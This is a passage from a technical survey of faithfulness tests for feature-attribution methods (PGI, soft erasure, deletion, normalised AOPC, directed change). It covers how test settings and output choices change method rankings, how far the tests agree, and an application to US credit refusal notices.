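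When PGI is computed on text by masking words, it measures the effect of removing them, as comprehensiveness does. A method's PGI on tables is therefore a poor guide to its PGI on text.

A language model represents each word by an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. For their comparison methods, Kroeger and colleagues computed a score for each number and added these up to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores can cancel in this sum, as they can when scores are added across one-hot columns.

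Zhao and Aletras proposed a less drastic alternative to deleting words in 2023, called soft erasure. It uses the attribution scores as probabilities, so a word with a higher score is more likely to stay in the text, or more likely to disappear, depending on the test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a version for models that generate text. The attribution gives each word a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps word i with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test does the reverse and removes it with probability sᵢ. The scores are

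Soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

Each D is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities for the altered text and for the original. D₀ is the distance after erasing every word, D_keep is from the sufficiency test, and D_remove is from the comprehensiveness test. Higher scores are better on both tests.

Huang and Chan point out that the size of the scores determines how much text remains. If one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the sufficiency test keeps 60 per cent of the words on average. If another method gives half those scores, the test keeps 30 per cent on average. The first method will probably get a better result, although both rank the words identically.

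In the extreme case, an attribution could give every word a score of 1. The sufficiency test would then keep the whole text, and the comprehensiveness test would erase all of it. Both formulas would give 1, the highest possible value for sufficiency, even though the attribution doesn't distinguish between the words.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

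(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Every method then keeps the same expected share of words in the sufficiency test and removes the same share in the comprehensiveness test. This is repeated for values of π from 0 to 1, and the reported result is the area under the resulting curve. An attribution that gives every word the same score below 1 now does no better than random masking.

The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of scale, so the way a method normalises its scores can still affect the result. With π = 0.3, the first method's scores in the example become about 0.73, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.03, while the second method's stay at 0.45, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15. The test now keeps the same number of words on average for both methods, but it keeps the top word much more often for the first.

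Huang and Chan also run the test in two ways. One lets the model recompute its attention weights after the erasure, so the output may change partly because attention has shifted to other words. The other keeps the attention weights from the original text, which isolates the effect of the erased words' content. In experiments with Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own attribution method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency test.

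A similar imbalance can arise in tabular data when an attribution ranks one-hot columns separately. PGI perturbs the same number of columns for every attribution, but five columns could be five features for one attribution and five categories of one feature, occupation, for another. Giving each categorical feature a single rank avoids this imbalance.

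## Studies of the test's settings

Besides the flip probability, PGI depends on k, the kind of noise, the number of random draws, the scaling of the features, and whether the model's output is a probability or its log-odds. The tester has to choose all of these, and theory gives little guidance on most of them, so researchers have measured how much they change the result.

### How many features, and what kind of noise

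Barr and colleagues varied k on Spambase, a collection of emails for training spam filters. Most of its 57 features give the frequency of a particular word or character. They trained a small neural network and explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, using four baselines: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, five emails of the opposite class, and the five emails most similar to the one in question. Random scores served as a control. With Gaussian noise, the winner depended on k:

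| k | Baseline with the highest PGI |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 11 | Opposite class |
| 12 to 41 | Training sample |
| Above 41 | Median |

The random scores beat the median baseline at the value of k singled out for comparison, but the median baseline came first for every k above 41.

Which baseline wins most often can depend on k, because small and large values of k test different parts of a ranking. At k = 50, the test perturbs 50 of the 57 features for every attribution, so the scores differ only because of the seven features each attribution leaves out. An attribution can be bad at finding the most important features and good at finding the least important ones. Averaging over k combines the two, but the result still depends on the range of k. For k = 1 to 14, the top quarter of the features, which OpenXAI seems to use, the opposite-class baseline wins most often. Over the full range, the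 training sample wins most often.

Barr and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with values drawn from the data, and the order of the baselines changed. They interpret the random scores' win as a sign that Gaussian noise worked worse in this case. Most emails contain few of the words, so a value drawn from the data is usually zero, which amounts to deleting the word. Gaussian noise instead changes each frequency slightly and can make it negative. Integrated Gradients measures contributions, so it should do better when the test removes words. The comparison covers only one network and one dataset.

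Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same dependence on a larger scale. They scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, with 11 ways of replacing pixels, and the ranking of the methods varied greatly with the replacement. They also prove for linear models that, as in the earlier worked example, the best method depends on the replacement. If zeros replace the removed values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are optimal. If the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are. (The noise must not average zero, because deletion counts the direction of each change and the changes would cancel.)

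Insertion ranked the methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as an advantage. A ranking can be stable across settings because the settings share a flaw. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. The test starts from an image with no original pixels, so it favours whichever method produces images resembling the training data fastest.

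### An exact calculation for tree models

The number of random draws matters too. Gajewski and colleagues eliminated this setting for models that sum the outputs of many decision trees, but had to change the score to do so.

A decision tree sends each input to one of its leaves, and each leaf holds a number. The ordinary prediction gap for a single tree is easy to compute by multiplying each leaf's distance from the original output by the probability that the noise sends the input there, then adding the results. With many trees, the gap depends on the absolute change in the sum of their outputs, so the same method needs the probability of every combination of leaves. Forty trees with 16 leaves each have about 10⁴⁸ combinations, although many can't occur.

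Gajewski and colleagues therefore square the change instead of taking its absolute value:

PG²(x, S) = E[ (f(x′) − f(x))² ] = E[f(x′)²] − 2f(x)E[f(x′)] + f(x)²

Like the absolute value, the square keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling, but it leaves only products of two leaf values. The 640 leaves in the example form only about 205,000 pairs. The algorithm handles each pair as follows:

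1. For each leaf, find the range of every feature that leads to it.
2. Take the overlap of the two leaves' ranges.
3. For each feature without noise, check that the input's value lies in the overlap. If it doesn't, the pair has probability 0.
4. For each feature with noise, calculate the probability that the noisy value lies in the overlap.
5. Multiply these probabilities together, then multiply by the two leaf values.

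For example, suppose one tree splits income at 0.5, another at 0.6, and an applicant's income is 0.7. With σ = 0.1, the noisy income has a 13.6 per cent probability of falling between 0.5 and 0.6, where it reaches the first tree's upper leaf and the second tree's lower leaf.

The algorithm walks down the trees in an order that changes only one feature's range at each step, so it updates only one probability each time. For a model with n nodes, the total time grows in proportion to n². The noise can have any distribution, but it must be independent across features.

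Squaring the gap can change which feature looks most important. Suppose noise on one feature changes the output by 1 on 5 per cent of draws and otherwise leaves it unchanged, while noise on another always changes it by 0.1. The ordinary gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the second feature ranks higher, but the squared gaps are 0.05 and 0.01, which puts the first on top. Gajewski and colleagues think that emphasising large changes is generally good for a concise explanation. In a linear model, squaring doesn't change the ranking.

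Because the exact value was available, the study could measure the error from sampling. It used three datasets: wine quality, Californian house prices, and the severity of Parkinson's disease estimated from voice recordings. For a single tree on the wine data, 100 draws took about as long as the exact algorithm and had an average error of 13 per cent. The error fell to about 5 per cent when the draws were spread more evenly than random draws would be. The exact algorithm was slower for models with up to 40 trees. In the same time, sampling could make 4,000 to 20,000 draws, with errors of 1 to 2 per cent.

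OpenXAI uses 100 draws, but its scores are more precise than you would expect from the 13 per cent figure. For a linear model and one feature, 100 draws give an average error of 11 per cent for the squared gap and 6 per cent for the ordinary one. Averaging over 1,000 test inputs reduces either error to well below 1 per cent. Sampling error is therefore a problem mainly when comparing two explanations of a single prediction, where a few thousand draws would be safer.

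### A ranking designed for its own test

Gajewski and colleagues also tested the greedy ranking described earlier, which repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the squared gap. The table shows how often this ranking and SHAP put the same feature first in the larger models. The last column gives the rate for a feature picked at random.

| Dataset | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | Random pick |
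| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine quality, 11 features | 13% | 21% | 39% | 9% |
| House prices, 8 features | 19% | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Parkinson's disease, 17 features | 14% | 23% | 37% | 6% |

With small noise, the two methods agree only slightly more often than by chance. With large noise, which can cross thresholds further from the input, they agree more often.

Which ranking was better depended on which of three tests was used. The greedy ranking nearly always scored higher on the squared gap, with 0.024 against SHAP's 0.013 on the wine data at σ = 0.1. It scored lower only in some cases where the noise used to produce the ranking and the noise in the test differed tenfold in scale.

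The next test replaced each input's top-ranked features with random values from the data, averaged the model's predictions, and measured their error against the true outcomes. A larger error means a better ranking. The two methods did about equally well on wine and Parkinson's disease, but the greedy ranking did better on house prices at the two smaller noise scales. This test may not be very reliable, because on all three datasets SHAP's error was smaller after randomising three features than after randomising one, even though the model had less information.

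SHAP outperformed the greedy rankings in the retraining test. Gajewski and colleagues trained a separate model for every possible set of one to three missing features, or 231 models for the wine data. They predicted each outcome with the model that lacked that input's top-ranked features. Removing the features SHAP ranked highest caused the larger error in 26 of 27 comparisons. For house prices, removing one feature gave a typical error of about 81,000 dollars with SHAP and 72,000 to 75,000 with the greedy rankings. Retraining measures the information in the data, so the result doesn't prove that SHAP describes the original model better.

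The greedy ranking's success on the squared gap is weak evidence of its quality, because the method chose features using the same formula that scored them. An explainer tuned to one test also needs to do well on a different kind of test before its score is good evidence of quality.

A recent image method seems at first to be a counterexample. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce rankings that do well on insertion and deletion. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with those tests. The network also did well on a test it hadn't been trained for, which measures how much of an image one must black out before the predicted class changes. For one classifier, the share of the image was 17 per cent with the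 new method and 24 per cent with RISE.

But that test also removes pixels in order of importance, and blacking them out was one of the three replacements used in training. Møller and colleagues also report that their method gives stable maps when the input changes slightly, and different maps when the classifier's weights are random. Both properties are useful, but a map can have them and still rank the pixels wrongly. Møller and colleagues didn't try the retraining test, on which the greedy ranking lost.

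### Comparing scores between models

Researchers sometimes compare faithfulness scores between models, for instance to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that even perfect explanations can get different scores on different models. They compare two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

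f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and their weights determine the correct ranking of features. The comprehensiveness of the correct ranking, averaged over all four removal steps, is 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂. The score is higher for f₂ because that model concentrates its weight on one feature, so its output falls sooner. PGI has the same problem of scoring two correct rankings differently, with 0.040 for f₁ and 0.058 for f₂ at σ = 0.1.

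Interactions between features also change the best possible score. In an example from Edin and colleagues, if a model needs only one feature from each of two pairs, removing the first feature of a pair has no effect, and the highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the model needs both features of each pair, the highest is 0.925.

Their remedy is to find the highest and lowest scores that any ranking could get for the same model and input, and to rescale the actual score:

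normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order, and 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. For longer texts, the researchers use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five partial orders was enough on most of their datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000. With five, a text of 100 words took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes.

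The study covered 12 language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the average upper limit on the score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. For comprehensiveness, the correlation between the rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 to 0.93 for models, depending on the dataset, and 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods.

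Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores between models. In one, Hase and colleagues showed that training with masked words lowered the comprehensiveness of the best explanation they could find on BoolQ. The scores before and after that training both come from a search for the best explanation, so they estimate the highest score each model allows. The fall therefore doesn't mean that explanations of the new model are less faithful.

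When the model is a logistic regression, normalising PGI would also stop borderline applicants from dominating the average. But if all rankings get nearly the same score for an applicant, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and sampling error can determine the result. A tester could leave out such applicants or use more draws for them.

### Feature scaling and the model's output

Because the tester adds noise after scaling the features, the scaling determines how much noise each feature receives. Standardising gives all features the same noise relative to their standard deviations, while min-max scaling gives them the same noise relative to their ranges. In a dataset of 1,000 rows, a uniformly distributed feature has a range of about 3.5 standard deviations, and a normally distributed one has a range of about 6.5. Min-max scaling therefore gives the normally distributed feature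 nearly twice as much noise relative to its standard deviation.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a linear model's output rises by 1 for each standard deviation of feature A, which is uniformly distributed, and by 0.8 for each standard deviation of feature B, which is normally distributed.

| Scaling, with σ = 0.1 | Gap for A | Gap for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardised | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| Min-max | 0.28 | 0.41 |

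SHAP scores for this model are the same under both scalings because they are in units of the model's output. The same SHAP explanation can therefore get a good PGI under one scaling and a bad PGI under the other. Gradients depend on the scaling, so computing them on the same scaled features as the test keeps them consistent with it.

The tester must also choose which output to measure. Shanklin and colleagues allow either a probability or a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. With two classes, the logit is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The 2026 paper *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* gives an example in which two cues support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. An equal fall in log-odds, from 0.85 to −0.85, would lower the probability from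 0.70 to 0.30.

When the test measures changes in probability, the result also depends on the direction of the change. From a probability of 0.989, lowering the log-odds by 1.7 reduces the probability by 0.046, but raising them by 1.7 increases it by only 0.009. A feature that can only strengthen a confident prediction therefore looks unimportant. Log-odds avoid this problem but exaggerate changes in tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. Probabilities seem the better choice if a bank acts on them, and log-odds if an engineer wants to know how the model combines evidence from its features.

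The choice between probabilities and logits affects the attribution as well as the test. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares attributions of both outputs on image classifiers. In that benchmark, methods related to GradCAM tended to do better when explaining probabilities, and methods related to Integrated Gradients did better when explaining logits. A comparison between attribution methods is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which output each method explained and which output the test measured.

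### Restoring the sign

PGI doesn't depend on whether an attribution's scores are positive or negative. In the loan example, if an explanation gave the missed payment a score of +0.15 instead of −0.15, wrongly indicating that it helped the applicant, the PGI would stay the same. Tests that take direction into account can catch this mistake, but they can also penalise correct gradients.

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) traces the second problem to the direction in which a feature moves. Suppose a test replaces an applicant's debt with the average of 8,000 euros. For someone who owes 10,000, the debt falls and the probability of repayment rises by 0.04. For someone who owes 3,000, the debt rises and the probability falls by 0.10. The gradient is correctly −0.02 per thousand euros in both cases. Judged only by the change in output, debt would count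 as evidence against repayment for the first person and as evidence for repayment for the second.

Their solution multiplies each change by two signs:

directed change = sign of the score × sign of the feature's movement × change in the output

The directed change is positive in both cases, at 0.04 and 0.10. It would be negative if the attribution had the wrong sign. The test replaces features one at a time, from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and uses the area between the two curves as the score.

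Iselborn and colleagues tried this on credit records from the HELOC dataset and on photographs of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each. Under the undirected test, the gradient did only slightly better than random scores on the linear models, even though a linear model's gradient is exactly its weights. Under the directed test, the gradient did much better than the other methods, and SHAP often did worse than random on the linear HELOC model. The methods' scores overlapped more for the neural networks, and the effect was weaker on images, where each step changes many pixels in different directions.

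The directed test uses a fixed baseline instead of random draws. On the skin images, it needed 40 model evaluations, compared with 640 for infidelity, and was typically about ten times as fast. But the baseline is itself a setting, and the size of each change still depends on the distance to it. In a linear model, the change is the slope times that distance, so the gradient gets a perfect score for its signs but not necessarily for its ranking of the features.

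The directed test and infidelity mostly ranked attributions similarly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.71 in absolute value. But on the HELOC neural network, they tended to rank different versions of LIME in opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to infidelity, because its scores were nearly identical for many versions, but the two tests may instead measure somewhat different things.

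The same idea would work with PGI. For each draw, the tester could multiply the change in the output by the signs of the score and the noise. In the loan example at k = 1, the correct sign for missed payments would give +0.048 and the wrong one −0.048, whereas ordinary PGI gives 0.048 for both. With several features in the top-k set, the tester would have to perturb them one at a time or decide how to combine their signs.

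### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

This freedom lets an evaluator look for settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did so deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared the plain gradient, a version of SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method from the 2015 paper on handwritten digits. Their test is a form of deletion, so lower scores are better. They considered only settings that other researchers commonly use. Three step sizes, three ways of replacing pixels, and the choice of whether to normalise the attribution scores gave 18 combinations.

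On handwritten digits, replacing pixels with uniform noise put the gradient first with 20.2 and LRP last with 25.2. Blurring the pixels instead put LRP first with 19.3 and the gradient second with 23.0. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 43.5 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Gradient | 25.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
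| SHAP | 26.4 | 20.0 | 19.6 |

They were less successful on the other two datasets, pictures of clothing and ImageNet, where the gradient stayed first in every comparison they report. Yet the gradient's average rank over all 18 combinations was the worst of the three on both datasets. A result that holds under several settings may therefore still be untypical.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and reporting the average rank, so that an evaluator gains little by picking a favourable combination. On a scale where 0 means always ranked first, LRP had the best average over all four datasets (0.29), followed by SHAP (0.31) and the gradient (0.41). The difference between LRP and SHAP is tiny compared with the variation between settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues also suggest a public database of standardised results, so that researchers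 can compare methods without choosing new settings each time.

Both safeguards have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Someone still has to list the reasonable settings, and an evaluator could manipulate that list. The average rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison, and the amount of computation grows quickly as more settings are varied. For PGI, three ranges of k, two kinds of noise, three noise scales, two scalings and two outputs already make 72 combinations.

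An average rank is also harder to interpret when the settings measure different properties. If half the combinations add small noise and half replace values with the mean, the gradient will tend to do well in the first half and SHAP in the second. Their average ranks could then be equal even though each method is clearly better for one purpose. It would be more informative to average only over settings that test the same property, such as several small values of σ, and to report results for small noise and replacement separately.

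## Comparisons between tests, and a case from consumer credit

Changing a test's settings can change which attribution scores best, and different tests can also disagree. Real data usually has no known correct attributions to show which test is right, so several studies have run multiple tests on the same explanations and measured how much the tests agree.

### Three tests on five datasets

Barr and colleagues compared PGI with the two other measures from their shuffling experiment: the area under the ablation curve and the bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shapes of sets of explanations. They used their artificial dataset and four real ones: Adult Income, German Credit, Spambase and Human Activity Recognition, which has 561 features. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset, then explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients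 and two versions of SHAP, using four baselines for each method. This gave 12 sets of explanations, and they added random scores as a control. They ranked all the sets by each test and computed the rank correlations between the tests.

They report "little consensus" between the tests, whichever of three correlation measures they used. But in their lists of the three best explanations for each dataset, PGI and the ablation curve have the same three, in the same order, on all five datasets. With 13 candidates, two unrelated tests would have a 1 in 1,716 chance of matching like this on any one dataset. The bottleneck distance shared only 4 of the 15 top-three places with them, close to the roughly 3.5 expected by chance.

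The bottleneck distance provides only weak evidence against the other two. Barr and colleagues point out that it selects whichever candidate most resembles the rest, without measuring whether that explanation is good. If most candidates are poor, it will probably select a poor one.

They also found discrepancies between PGI and the ablation curve, which must be further down the rankings if the published lists are right. The two may agree at the top partly because of which explanation methods were compared. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both measure contributions, and the comparison left out the plain gradient, the kind of explanation for which small noise and replacement tend to give opposite results.

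### Reliability checks from psychology

An earlier study borrowed its methods from psychological testing, where a test can give consistent results without measuring the right thing, but can't measure the right thing without giving consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, explained a network's predictions for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network, and scored the results with three tests:

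- the area over the perturbation curve when the most relevant pixels go first (higher is better)
- the same area when the least relevant pixels go first (lower is better)
- a score that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in the output with the attribution scores (higher is better)

They first asked whether a test ranks the attribution methods in the same order for every image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

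α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means the test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and 0 means the orders are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The pixel-by-pixel test scored as low as 0.04. The averages over all the images were very precise, so a test can reliably rank methods on average but help little in predicting which will score best on the next image.

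However, a low alpha isn't necessarily caused by error in the test. If SHAP really is more faithful for one image and the gradient for another, a test without any error would also rank the two methods differently for those images.

The results depended heavily on the order of removal. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on how the researchers replaced the pixels. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best and gradient times input came last. A top score for an edge detector is clearly wrong, and Tomsett and colleagues attribute it to the way pixels were replaced. Both top methods give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour destroys little information. They also found that negative scores affected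 the results, because the test removed the most negative pixels first instead of those closest to zero. On the 1,600 images where the network was least confident, the methods with negative scores did better than random after all.

They then correlated the tests with each other across the images, separately for each method.

| Pair of tests | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
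| Pixel by pixel; most relevant first | 0.00 (SHAP) | 0.34 (gradient) |
| Pixel by pixel; least relevant first | −0.22 (deep Taylor) | −0.09 (SHAP, edge detector) |
| Most relevant first; least relevant first | 0.11 (edge detector) | 0.77 (SHAP) |
| Most relevant first, with average or random colours | 0.57 (edge detector) | 0.77 (SHAP) |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the tests don't, in general, measure the same quantity. A lower score is better when the test changes the least relevant pixels first, so if these are correlations of the raw scores, the 0.77 in the third row means that images with a good score on one test tend to have a bad score on the other. A likely reason is that some predictions drop sharply whichever pixels change, which raises both scores. Correlations across images therefore partly reflect differences between the images, a problem that Barr and colleagues avoided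 by correlating rankings of explanations.

The study covers one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise developers to use several tests.

### A benchmark on 32 tabular datasets

Agreement can also be low because one test works in nearly the same way as one of the attribution methods. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, May 2026) compares LIME, feature ablation and a version of SHAP on 32 datasets, with a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted tree model trained on each. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and uses the change in the output as that feature's score.

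They used two tests of faithfulness. Faithfulness Estimate is the pixel-by-pixel test from the previous study, applied to columns. Selectivity removes features cumulatively, as deletion does. They also measured average sensitivity, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The table gives the range of average scores across ten bands of model performance, for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

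| Measure | Feature ablation | SHAP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.57 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.07 to 0.64 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Feature ablation clearly beats the other two methods on Faithfulness Estimate but has almost no advantage on Selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the first result reflects a shared perturbation logic, and the formulas support this. Feature ablation's score for feature i is f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced), and Faithfulness Estimate correlates the scores with this same difference. If both use the same replacement values, the correlation is exactly 1 for any model whose features don't all have the same effect. Pereira and colleagues therefore consider Selectivity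 the fairer test for feature ablation, but the three methods' averages on it differ by at most about 0.04 within each performance band.

LIME's poor result may be due more to its settings than to the method itself. Pereira and colleagues attribute the result to LIME's sensitivity to the width of the neighbourhood. LIME also fitted its linear model to only 200 artificial inputs, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. On the third measure, LIME is far more stable than SHAP, though a stable explanation can still be wrong.

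### Noise or different targets

Two tests can disagree because their scores are noisy or because they measure different things, and a low correlation alone doesn't reveal which. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same quantity with independent random errors. If the reliability r of each test is the share of its variance that isn't error, the correlation between their scores is

√(r₁ × r₂)

Two tests of the same target correlate at only 0.5 when half of each test's variance is error. Tests can also disagree without such error. In the linear model with weights 2, 1 and 0.5, noise and replacement can give opposite results for SHAP and the gradient even when both tests use exact values.

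Recent comparisons show signs of both causes. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness test and several others. Infidelity and a test of monotonicity correlated with none of the rest. Those two also failed to distinguish the attribution methods statistically, and a test that fails to do so will rank the methods almost at random. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that tests with similar formulas tend to rank explanations similarly, which suggests that dissimilar tests measure different things. It warns that choosing several tests with the same mechanism can bias the selection of an explanation. Agreement among four variants of deletion, for example, shouldn't outweigh the result of one test of another kind.

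An evaluator can separate the two causes by repeating each test with new random draws. If a test gives different results when repeated, it needs more draws before the evaluator compares it with another test. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar procedure for attribution methods that disagree. Before calling the disagreement substantive, an evaluator should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compare their baselines, and measure the approximation error of each.

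### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues provide a way to locate differences between targets by describing each test in terms of three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the responses into one score. The framework covers only tests of a fixed model, not tests that retrain it.

In this form, each PGI comparison uses a random value of k from the tested range and adds noise to the top-k features to get x′. The response is |f(x) − f(x′)|, and a larger response is more favourable. The score is the mean response. Averaging over random values of k gives the same result as computing PGI for each k and then averaging. The table shows how three other tests differ from PGI. Faithfulness correlation belongs to the same family as infidelity.

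| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI | Noise on the top-k set | Any change | Mean |
| PGU | Noise on all other features | No change | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Top-ranked words deleted | A fall in the original score | One comparison |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by a baseline | A fall in step with the set's total attribution | Correlation |

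An example from their appendix shows that such differences are enough to reverse a ranking. A model has four features that are either on or off, and its output is 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, and switching off features 2, 3 and 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. The output is 7 with only features 2 and 3 on, 6 with only 3 and 4, 5 with only 1 and 4, and 1 with only 1 and 2. Three explanations give the features these scores:

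| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 | 28 |

B beats C on sufficiency because keeping features 2 and 3 leaves an output of 7, while keeping 3 and 4 leaves 6. C beats B on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves an output of 1, while removing 2 and 3 leaves 5. Explanation A comes last on both tests, even though it gives the exact effect of switching off each feature on its own. The tests use no random draws here, so noise can't explain these rankings.

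Shanklin and colleagues consider three accounts of why tests disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share an idea that leaves some choices open, or they might agree on the quantity but measure it with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second account. All eight tests they examined judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but they check different claims about those outputs. For example, a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness checks, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency checks.

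This explanation fits the example well, where everything is exact. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement on real data has the same cause. In the results of Tomsett and colleagues, some of the disagreement came from an evident flaw in the replacement method.

### Refusal notices from US lenders

Where the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, Shanklin and colleagues try to settle them by considering what the explanation is used for. Their example is the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse credit.

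The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

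The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in 2022 that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance. A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's effects test, which concerns practices with discriminatory effects, but the duty to give reasons remains in force.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

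1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use a Shapley method to divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues turn this into a test of notices that give a fixed number of reasons. The test switches random groups of factors to the reference's values and records how far the log-odds of default fall. A notice's score is the correlation between that fall and the share of the notice's reasons included in the switched group. They prove that, with suitable weights on the groups, the highest-scoring notices are exactly those the bank's procedure selects. The test therefore can't independently check the procedure, but it makes the procedure's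 choices explicit.

They think the purpose of the notice largely settles the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the applicant should be compared with the standard for approval, as in the first official example. A notice is also meant to help people see where they fell short, which favours a reference close to the pass mark over an outstanding applicant. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

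The loan model from the beginning shows how much depends on this. The applicant earns 60,000 euros, owes 10,000, missed one payment and gets 0.55, where approval requires 0.60. Income above 50,000 euros adds nothing in this model, so the applicant's income counts as 50,000. The model adds up separate effects, so each factor's contribution to the probability is simply its difference from the reference:

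| Reference (income, debt, missed payments) | Reference's output | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000, 2,000, none | 0.86 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| 40,000, 10,000, none | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 50,000, 7,500, one | 0.60 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

The main reason is debt with the favourable reference and the missed payment with the second one. The third reference is exactly at the pass mark, like the second, but it makes debt the only reason. So choosing a reference close to the pass mark does not determine the main reason. Averaging over many applicants near the mark, as in the first official example, would remove some of the freedom in choosing a reference. The second official example uses all applicants, so the law permits the choice Shanklin and colleagues favour but does not require it.

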